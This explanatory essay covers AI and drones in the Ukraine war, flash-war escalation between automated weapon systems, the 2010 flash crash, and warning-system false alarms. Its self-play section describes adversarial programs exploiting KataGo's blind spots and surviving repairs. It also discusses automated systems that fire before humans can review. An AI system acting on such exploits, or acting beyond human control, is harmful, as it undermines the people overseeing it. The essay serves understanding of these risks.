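The F-35 figures come from September 2025, when 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace and Dutch fighters helped shoot some of them down. The figure for interceptor drones is a range because sources also disagree on their price. Kostiuk and colleagues say they cost about $1,000 each, but an article they cite gives a price of $2,500 for the Sting, one of the best-known models.

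These prices equal the cost of stopping a drone only if every interceptor hits. If only one in three does, Ukraine spends between $3,000 and $7,500 on interceptors for each drone it stops, which is still less than the attacker paid for the drone. Radars, microphones and crews cost extra. Crews are also scarce because the army needs people at the front. Dignitas, a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone operators, has proposed defence teams with three civilians for every soldier, where the soldiers would still control the armed interceptors.

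The cost ratio can also mislead because it leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have hit. Spending $1 million to save a $50 million power station is sensible even if the drone cost only $20,000, but it is hard to repeat night after night. Ukraine's stocks of Patriot missiles were running low in 2026, according to Breaking Defense. Its fighter jets had destroyed well over 2,500 drones, and pilots were using cannon and cheap rockets to save missiles, but so much flying was wearing out the aircraft faster than Ukraine could sustain. Production rates and remaining stocks are therefore a better guide to how long a defence can last than the price of a single shot.

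### Move and counter-move in Ukraine

Cheap interceptor drones are the latest of several inventions in Ukraine that have given one side an advantage until the other found a response. In spring 2022, small commercial camera drones let Ukrainian troops see Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia brought in truck-mounted jammers, which drown out a drone's radio signals, and by autumn the Ukrainians had modified their drones to cope with the jamming. In early 2023, both armies began relying on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. During that year, jammers shrank from several tonnes to as little as one kilogram, so individual soldiers and vehicles could carry them.

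One way to counter jamming is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. The pilot picks a target, and software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. In March 2025, CSIS reported that this raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But such drones were still rare. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in total and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones.

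Another way to avoid jamming is to replace the radio with a thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. This leaves no radio signal to jam or detect, but the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Ukraine experimented with these drones from 2022 but struggled to produce them in large numbers, and Russia increased its own production from November 2024. Ukraine has responded mostly with physical measures, such as wire barriers that cut the cables and microphones that pick up the sound of the motors.

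The jamming race continues for long-range drones, which fly too far to trail a fibre-optic cable and often depend on satellite navigation. Kostiuk and colleagues' claim that the fibre-optic drone made this race obsolete is therefore too strong. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia kept fitting its long-range Geran drones with antennas that resist jamming better, with a new version every two or three months in early 2025. Even so, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans on some nights.

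Ukraine began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with small interceptors in 2023, and by 2025 it had fielded faster ones to hunt Shaheds. Russia used a jet-powered drone against Kyiv in June 2025 and added rear-facing cameras that autumn so operators could see interceptors coming from behind. In summer 2026, a spokesperson for the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall told Breaking Defense that the jet-powered drones were too fast for the interceptors that had worked against earlier models. By then Russia had also introduced a stronger airframe for high speeds. In August, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had stopped making the first jet-powered version.

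Some advantages depend on the weather. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began advancing in thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine switched many drones to thermal cameras, which detect heat. Russia's average gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the month, according to an article by David Axe for the think tank CEPA. The new cameras probably contributed to the fall, but the timing alone doesn't show how much.

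| Advantage | When it began | What weakened it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's camera drones | Spring 2022 | Truck-mounted jammers | A few months |
| Radio-controlled attack drones, on both sides | Early 2023 | Portable jammers | Less than a year at full strength |
| Drones that home in after losing their link | 2024 | Camouflage and dummy targets, in part | Still useful in early 2026 |
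| Russia's fibre-optic drones | November 2024 | Barriers and new sensors, in part | More than a year |
| Ukraine's interceptors against Shaheds | 2025 | Rear cameras and jet engines | Months against the newest drones, longer against slow ones |
| Russian attacks under fog | October 2025 | Thermal cameras | About two months |

According to CEPA, Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA estimated in 2025 that new drones and defences appeared every two weeks to three months. Several of the advantages in the table lasted much longer. The difference probably depends on how much the other side has to change. Operators can respond to a new radio frequency by retuning their jammers, but retuning will not stop a drone that has no radio. The Institute for the Study of War reported in *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* that Ukraine had an overall drone advantage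 again in summer 2026, and expected the benefits to last until Russia adapted.

### Ten weeks to a trial

NATO has tried to match this pace. In March 2025 it held a competition in Poland for ways to stop Russian glide bombs, which aircraft release from far away and which then steer themselves to a target. The winners were an interceptor drone from Germany's Tytan, software from France's Alta Ares that predicts a bomb's path, and a "drone wall" from France's Atreyd. All three were entering field tests in France by early June, "barely 10 weeks from concept to field trial", according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *JATEC and NATO Advance Innovation for the Front Lines* (2025).

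A defence still has a long way to go after a field trial. NATO was still arranging contracts for the winners in February 2026, 11 months after the competition, according to *AI solutions against Shahed drones, a ‘drone wall’, and autonomous defence systems* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). It was also still arranging contracts for the winners of a second competition, held in June 2025 to find defences against fibre-optic drones. In the 11 months after the first competition, Russia and Ukraine could have gone through between four and 24 rounds of drone development at the pace Bendett describes.

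In a later test of the glide-bomb defence, a radar tracked a dummy target in bad weather and AI-powered software guided an interceptor along a pre-calculated path, according to *JATEC and NATO Allied Command Transformation test new solutions*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The ministry did not say whether the interceptor hit the target. Alta Ares has better evidence of its software's performance against drones, since the ministry reports confirmed combat engagements against Shaheds and Gerberas.

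### Training on a real war

Software that recognises targets needs examples to learn from, such as an image in which a grey patch under some branches is labelled as a tank. Ukraine has more of these examples than its allies do. On 12 March 2026, it announced that it would let allies train drone AI on its battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The data includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*.

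Partners send their training code to a secure platform, which trains the model but never gives them the images or lets them copy the data, a ministry official explains in United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. This lets Ukraine share the data's benefits while limiting the risk of a leak. Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 that gives it access. The UK was considering using the data for target identification and decision support, according to a British defence source cited in Rozouvan (2026), *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

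Real footage includes details that a simulation's designers might not think to add, such as how a driver swerves to avoid a drone or how a tank looks on a thermal camera when its crew has tried to hide it. The ministry says that a system trained on this data detects 70 per cent of all targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. That would greatly help soldiers who would otherwise have to watch the video themselves. But the detection rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the system marks harmless objects as targets, because software can detect more real targets simply by marking more objects.

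The data also comes from one war, and Kostiuk and colleagues warn that NATO's future conflicts are unlikely to have the same geography, climate or countermeasures. A model trained to find Russian tanks in Ukrainian fields may do badly with boats off a tropical coast, another case of distribution shift. Continuous updates help models adapt to changes within Ukraine, but they cannot provide images from future wars.

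### Searching for counter-moves in simulation

Developers can also use self-play to look for counter-moves before an enemy uses them. A program plays against copies of itself, and training makes the choices that led to wins more likely. The opponent improves as the program does, and nobody has to supply examples of good play. In a military version, one program could control the attacking drones and another the defences.

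The guarding game with two beaches shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose each side's program learns only to beat the other's latest version. Blue guards the north, so Red learns to land in the south. Blue then learns to guard the south, Red switches to the north, and Blue returns to guarding the north. This cycle could continue forever. If each program instead learns to beat the average of all its opponent's past choices, the fraction of the time that Blue guards the north will approach the best value, 7/11. Mathematicians have proved this for games of this kind, but a drone battle has far too many possible situations for a program to explore them all.

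*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tried a related method with software for robots. In two studies, opposing programs adapted to each other over eight generations. They developed defensive responses and ways to recover tasks that the opponent had disrupted, but some failures kept coming back. The paper recommends testing new versions against old opponents as well as the latest one.

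The best-documented weakness of self-play comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat it. This attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond to any position. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

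Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Most beginners could learn to see the danger, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. When KataGo examined 10 million possibilities before each move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker's win rate fell only to 72 per cent.

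A human could also carry out the attack without a computer's help. One member of the team, an expert player, studied records of the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

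KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47 per cent of games against the retrained program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs by training new attackers against each:

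| Repair | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| A year of training that included examples of known attacks | 91% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The first attacker used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly. The other two found new versions of the ring. The repairs made attacks harder in some conditions. The attacker that had won 81 per cent of games won only 4 per cent when the program that had gone through nine rounds searched eight times as many possibilities per move. But another attacker still won 42 per cent of games against that program, even when the program searched far more deeply.

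In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them once they were known. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks to train against, a different kind of self-play, or a defender that keeps learning while it plays might eventually produce a program without such weaknesses. Their results date from 2024, and newer methods may do better.

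Military systems differ from Go programs in ways that could make them either safer or more vulnerable. An enemy usually cannot run a copy of a drone's software thousands of times to look for mistakes. Ukraine encrypts its software partly to prevent this, according to CSIS. But the Go expert needed only records of past games, and both armies in Ukraine can watch each other's drones every day and collect the wreckage. Go also has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so it should be one of the easier settings for building a program without blind spots.

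Frequent updates offer some protection because last month's trick may no longer work. They cannot help against a weakness that nobody has exploited yet, so the danger is probably greatest at the start of a war, when each side meets the other's systems for the first time. Allies who train their software on the same data might also share the same weaknesses, much as different Go programs fell for the same trick. If a defence system has won a million simulated battles, its estimate of a 99 per cent chance of stopping a real attack may still be as poorly justified as KataGo's confidence was.

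### What people still do

Most drones in Ukraine still had a human pilot as of June 2026, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026). In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines remotely. Ukrainian officials say that when AI recommends attacking a target, the operator makes the final decision.

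Air defence has gone further, though it is unclear how far. Kostiuk and colleagues write that by 2025 the airspace behind the front had become "a zone of continuous automated engagements". They also say that interceptor drones worked only as part of a larger system that included human intervention. The second statement better fits the rest of their evidence, which shows software finding targets, predicting their paths and steering interceptors on the final approach, while people launch the interceptors and supervise.

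Large autonomous swarms, in which hundreds of drones would coordinate an attack among themselves, remained experimental in early 2026. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, trained on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, typically controlled three to eight drones at once. Front-line troops were cautious about larger groups because the drones have to keep communicating while the enemy tries to jam their signals.

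Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a demonstration by the American start-up Scout AI. A person typed a command, and a large AI model planned the mission and passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its position and released the drones, and one of them found and blew up a truck without further human control. This was a single staged test against an unarmed truck, and it does not show how the models would perform against jamming, decoys or an opponent's AI. The company said the system needed at least another year of development.

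Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, expects each side's machines to become much more closely connected. He told Reuters that if the war continued, it would become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years, with a single network overseeing the battlefield and the advantage going to the side whose system has more data and analyses it better. Ukraine plans to use software that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command, while people remain in charge.

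Tsvok's forecast of a war of operating systems is plausible, since parts of it already exist in DELTA and Virazh. Its date is harder to assess because Tsvok did not say how many decisions the software would have to make, or how quickly, for a war to qualify. A network that recommends artillery targets for a colonel to approve and one that launches interceptors by itself could both fit the description, but only the second could fire before a person had reviewed the decision.

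## When automated systems react to each other faster than people can

A network that launches interceptors by itself is much less dangerous when the weapons on the other side wait for a human order. The fear of a flash war is about two such networks facing each other. The argument has four steps:

1. Both sides let machines respond to an attack without waiting for a person's approval.
2. Each side's response triggers the other's.
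3. The exchange goes through many rounds before anyone can review it.
4. It ends in more violence than either government would have chosen.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine rival drone swarms patrolling close together during a political crisis. With a split second to react to signs of an attack, one swarm's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and counter-attack. The other swarm would then be under real attack. They argue that nobody could test such an interaction beforehand. Each side can practise against a simulation of the other's swarm, but neither will share its real software. They accept that this could happen only if both sides had autonomous weapons.

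Nobody has documented a flash war. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of one in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still presents it as hypothetical. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because two heavily automated forces have rarely faced each other in a crisis short of war. Even if there had been ten such crises, each with a 10 per cent risk of a flash war, the chance of seeing none would be 35 per cent. The war in Ukraine has brought far more drones into contact than any earlier war, but people still pilot most of them, and both armies were already trying to do each other as much damage as they could.

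### Growth and speed

The simplest model of an exchange makes every reply equal to the last move multiplied by a fixed number, the response factor. After n replies, the violence of a single move is

first move × (response factor)ⁿ

If each reply is 1.2 times as violent as the one before, twenty replies multiply the violence about 38 times. If each is 0.9 times as violent, twenty replies shrink it to about an eighth. Machines that reply every six seconds get through twenty replies in two minutes, while governments that reply once a day take twenty days, but the same factor leads to the same level of violence. The rule for how strongly each side responds determines whether the violence grows, and faster replies leave people less time to intervene.

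If the two sides have different factors, the product of the factors determines whether the fighting grows or dies down. Suppose Blue answers every attack with 1.5 times the force and Red answers with 0.6 times. Each full round multiplies the violence by 0.9, so the fighting dies down even though Blue escalates. If Red's factor is 0.8 instead, each round multiplies the violence by 1.2 and the fighting grows. In the model, one side can end the exchange if it is restrained enough, although a real government may find it hard to keep hitting back more weakly than it was hit.

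A factor can also exceed 1 without anyone intending it. Suppose both sides program their drones to reply exactly in kind, but each side's sensors overstate the damage by 10%. The real factor is then 1.1, and after twenty replies the violence is nearly seven times its starting level. Politics can also push the factor up. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes leaders who program red lines into their drones and tighten them during negotiations to look tough, until one violation sets off a response that crosses the next line. This scenario is invented and is not evidence, but a government could plausibly end up this way with a rule it would never have chosen calmly.

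Runaway growth can happen slowly. Altmann and Sauer recount how, in April 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers had reacted to each other for weeks until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers stepped in. Both had ample time to do so earlier, so presumably neither was looking.

### The flash crash of 2010

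The usual precedent for a flash war is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The staffs of two US financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

At 2.32 that afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target selling rate was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

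High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. Then, with too few other buyers, they began rapidly passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). These trades all counted as volume. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If the traders passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 20,000, it would aim to sell 1,800, although nobody new wanted to buy.

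The E-mini lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Buy orders shrank to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them. When trading resumed, prices steadied. The E-mini then climbed more than 40 points, or about 4 per cent, in three minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. By 3.08 it had nearly returned to its price before the fall.

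The five-second pause helped because it gave buyers a moment to place orders, though it was too short for anyone to work out what was happening. Nobody had switched off the fund's program, which kept selling until 2.51 as the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The pause also covered only one market, and some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40.

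Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Those traders and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the crash did not require any program to malfunction. That makes it a worrying precedent, because testing each program separately might have found nothing wrong.

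The crash therefore supports the second and third steps of the flash-war argument, that programs can drive each other within minutes to a result their owners did not want. It is a poorer guide to how a flash war would end. Low share prices attract buyers, which helps the market recover, but the destruction of drones does not attract anyone with a reason to restore calm. An exchange can also halt everyone's trades at once, whereas Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no authority above the two sides to enforce shared rules. Scharre likewise said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that there is no way to call a timeout in a war. Rivals would have to agree on a circuit breaker beforehand, as some proposals suggest.

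But a market is more fragile than an army in one way, because a share can lose 60 per cent of its price without anything physically moving, whereas a weapon has to reach a missile launcher to destroy it.

### What slows a war down

Ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers and cruise missiles can take several hours, according to Altmann and Sauer. If each side waited for the last missile to land before it replied, twenty replies with a 30-minute flight time would take ten hours, which is long enough for the presidents to telephone each other. This delay protects people only while both sides wait, because a side that replies as soon as it detects a launch removes most of it.

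Escalation also stops when forces run out. Suppose Blue and Red each have 40 drones near the disputed island, the first move uses up one drone, and each reply uses up 1.2 times as many as the last. With a reply every six seconds, Red runs out of drones on the sixteenth move, 90 seconds after the first. The exchange ends well before the violence reaches 38 times its starting level.

This is a good reason to doubt that a skirmish between drones could grow into a world war in two minutes. But both sides would lose nearly all their drones around the island before the people in their headquarters understood that anything had started. Without knowing who fired first, people would then make the decisions that could lead to a larger war.

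The remaining objection is that leaders do not want to lose control. CSIS argues that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis. Scharre notes that navies and armies have had automated air defences for decades but so far have not widely used the automatic modes in conflicts, which supports this. But leaders can keep the large decisions and still lose control of how the fighting begins, because someone has to decide before the crisis what the rules for returning fire will be.

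Those rules are hard to write. Scharre observes that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to judge what that means in the situation they face. A programmer has to turn the same order into instructions a drone can follow. An LLM might interpret the order sensibly, but LLMs were inconsistent in crisis games, sometimes choosing differently when asked the same question.

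Competition could also weaken leaders' caution about delegating decisions to machines. In 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, and would delegate authority only for things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He also conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. The objection that leaders are cautious is convincing as an account of what they prefer, but much less so as a prediction of what they would do if they were losing to faster machines.

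### Where delay offers the least protection

Work's two exceptions are fields where physical delay hardly matters. Jamming signals travel at the speed of light, so a jammer and the radio it targets can respond to each other many times a second. The transmitters' power limits how far the contest can escalate, and a lost signal does not kill anyone directly. The risk is that officers who can no longer reach their own forces will assume the worst.

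Drones at close range can reach each other too quickly for an officer to review a response. Two that are 300 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 100 kilometres an hour, meet in about five seconds. The small number of drones in the area would still limit the exchange.

Cyber operations look like the best candidate for a flash war because an attack can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second and copying a program does not use it up. But a flash war would also require two automated systems that attack each other, and automated cyber defences usually just disconnect a computer or block some traffic, which is a response factor of zero in the model. To hit back, a defence would have to identify an attacker who may be working through hijacked computers in a third country, and then find a way into the attacker's own systems. AI that finds software flaws quickly helps with getting in but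 not with identifying the attacker, so an automatic counter-attack could easily hit a country that had done nothing.

### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

The response factor in real crises has so far depended on people, and people seem to react more mildly when an attack destroys only a machine. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a plane with four people aboard for the other three. The rest of the scenario was identical.

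None of the four drone teams recommended retaliatory strikes, and all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three without drones is 1 in 35. The result is therefore stronger evidence than seven games might suggest, but seven teams are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

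The drone teams joked about sending the other country a bill. One team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams still worried about looking weak, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and threats of sanctions.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

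Two incidents that Lin-Greenberg describes fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. An incident in 2019 fits the pattern less well. After Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge, an Australian defence publication. The United States used cyberattacks instead. Trump held back because he had time to reconsider, which a program set to return fire within six seconds would not have allowed.

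The Forge argues that drones make escalation more likely overall, because commanders take greater risks when their own people are safe. It describes an incident in February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and then bombed the base it was launched from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the situation. The case shows that sending a drone can provoke a response. It doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's result, which concerns the side that loses a drone, because Israel had lost none and its second round of strikes followed the loss of a crewed jet.

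Both effects may be real. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports his later view that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. These effects could offset each other. The wargames do not provide the figures needed to check this, but if shoot-downs became five times as common and each was a fifth as likely to start a war, the overall risk would be unchanged.

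They also provide little evidence about machines that retaliate by themselves, since people flew the drones and chose the response. Automating the reply removes the restraint that Lin-Greenberg observed unless programmers build it in. In the strait, Blue's drones answered the loss of one drone by attacking the launcher that had shot it down. If three soldiers died at that launcher, Red's generals would be in much the same position as the teams that lost a crewed plane. The exchange would have gone from a lost drone to dead soldiers in seconds, and the people deciding what to do next would be angrier.

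*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, comes closer to a test of the flash-war argument. In their wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were in order to signal resolve. If a country does this by switching to automatic fire, the signal is dangerous because it leaves the country less time to reconsider. A single exploratory game cannot show how often any of this would happen.

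CSIS complained that claims about AI and escalation had been tested only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. In 2023, it ran two exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players faced a nuclear-armed rival and did not know that it was following a fixed script of escalation. Only one of the two groups knew how advanced the rival's AI was.

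The two groups' initial responses showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities talked more about reaching out to the rival. CSIS takes the results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. But the experiment had only 29 players, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also varied what people knew about the rival's AI and left every decision to people, so it did not test what happens when machines respond to each other.

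*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists speed as only one of several dangers and argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability. A government that is sure it could still retaliate tomorrow can let 90 seconds of drone fighting end and then investigate, but one that fears losing its missiles within the hour may feel that it has to act before it knows what happened.

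## Predictions of attack, false alarms and the pressure to strike first

How seriously to take a warning of attack depends on how often attacks happen, whether the warning comes from a satellite that detects missile launches or from a model that forecasts what an enemy will do next week.

Suppose that Red attacks in one week out of 10,000. Blue's warning system raises the alarm before 99 per cent of attacks, but also in 1 per cent of quiet weeks. Over a million weeks, Red would attack in 100, and the system would raise the alarm before 99 of those attacks. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 quiet weeks. An attack would therefore follow only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent. An officer who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate" could easily believe that an alarm means an attack is almost certain.

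Even if the system caught every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would hardly change. If it gave a false alarm in only one quiet week in 10,000, that chance would rise to about 50 per cent, but Blue would have to watch for nearly two centuries, on average, to see one false alarm. Blue also cannot measure how many attacks the system would catch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that there is no large set of nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated ones.

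The same alarm is much more likely to be correct in a crisis. If the chance of an attack this week is already 1 per cent, an alarm raises it to 50 per cent.

### When one alarm sets off another

A second alarm can be strong evidence of an attack. If Blue has several warning systems with the same error rates, and each makes mistakes independently, the chance of attack in a quiet period is about 50 per cent after two alarms and about 99 per cent after three.

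Now suppose that sunlight on a satellite's sensor sets off one alarm. Blue's commanders know that the chance of attack is only 1 per cent, but they put their missile crews on alert as a precaution. Red detects this and puts its own crews on alert. Blue's second system, which monitors Red's missile crews, raises another alarm. Blue then sends up its bombers, Red does the same, and Blue's third system, which monitors Red's airfields, raises a third alarm. Software that treats the three alarms as independent will now put the chance of attack at 99 per cent.

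The right answer is still about 1 per cent. Red would have reacted to Blue's moves whether or not Red was planning an attack, so its reactions are almost no evidence of its plans. To reach that answer, Blue's software needs a record of Blue's own moves and an estimate of how a peaceful Red would respond to them. This response is hard to estimate because Red keeps its alert procedures secret.

### The threshold for pre-emption

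How high a forecast must be before striking first seems worthwhile depends on the cost of each outcome. Suppose being struck first costs Blue 100, striking first costs it 70 whether or not an attack was coming, and peace costs nothing. If p is the probability that Red will attack, waiting costs 100p on average. Striking first is cheaper only if

100p > 70, or p > 70 per cent

If better tracking lets Blue destroy most of Red's missiles before launch, striking first might cost Blue only 20. The threshold then falls to 20 per cent, and one fewer mistaken alarm is enough to cross it:

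| Alarms treated as independent | Blue's forecast of attack | Strike if the threshold is 70%? | Strike if the threshold is 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | No | No |
| 2 | 50% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 99% | Yes | Yes |

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he warned that if it was low, even the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces could make a first strike look rational. His example was a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have strengthened an American first strike but done little to deter a Soviet one, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed them on the ground. Moscow would have had more to lose by waiting, and both sides' thresholds would have fallen.

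Better tracking has the same double effect. Suppose Red's losses start out the same as Blue's, and Blue's new tracking system raises what Red would lose by being struck first from 100 to 175. Red's threshold for striking first drops from 70 to 40 per cent, although its own weapons have not changed. Missiles that can survive an attack, such as those on submarines, have the opposite effect. If Blue would lose 100 whether it struck first or was struck first, it would gain nothing by attacking, even if it were certain that Red was about to attack.

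The threshold also depends on how badly Blue would fare if it waited and Red did not launch a nuclear attack. If Blue is losing a conventional war, and waiting would mean a loss of 40 even without a nuclear attack, the threshold falls from 70 to 50 per cent. With the improved tracking, striking first would mean a loss of 20, so it would look better than waiting even if Blue knew that Red would not attack.

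This calculation includes only Blue's losses and only two choices for Blue. A real government can also disperse its forces, call its rival or wait for another sensor to report. These options are usually much better than striking, if there is time for them.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Each side can also worry about the other's threshold. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), using the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

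Schelling found that such fears need not keep feeding each other between two calculating players. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), he gave each player a known probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Fear of the other player's attack then either added nothing to the danger or led both players to strike. In his example, striking first became worthwhile when the other player's probability passed 50 per cent. If both probabilities were 20 per cent, each player could see that the other had no good reason to strike, and neither chose to. If one of them was 80 per cent, the other player would strike in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, would strike too.

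The spiral also occurs when the players depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with a given radar, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it reacts, so it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and demands less evidence too. These adjustments can die down or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other, as with the response factors in an exchange of fire.

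In Schelling's model an alarm leads directly to an attack, and two sides that are equally unlikely to attack deliberately would both be safer without warning systems. They would struggle to enforce an agreement to make their systems less sensitive, because neither could see how much evidence the other required to raise an alarm. Software makes checking harder, since an engineer can change an alarm threshold by editing one number. But this argument against warning systems fails if governments respond to alarms by looking for more evidence instead of attacking.

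### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union's RYAN program, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", combined a computer model with a large spying effort to try to warn of a Western first strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives details of the model. The US government declassified most of the review in 2015.

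The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using the model in 1979. About 200 employees updated its data, and it combined 40,000 weighted items into a single measure of Soviet military, economic and political power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they would have preferred 70, and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

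Analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger, and the figure measured how much stronger it was. The figure gave no probability of an attack, so it was not a forecast. More data could improve the measurement but could not test the assumption. The items reportedly reflected what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. According to a CIA historical study (1997), memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 also influenced the whole programme.

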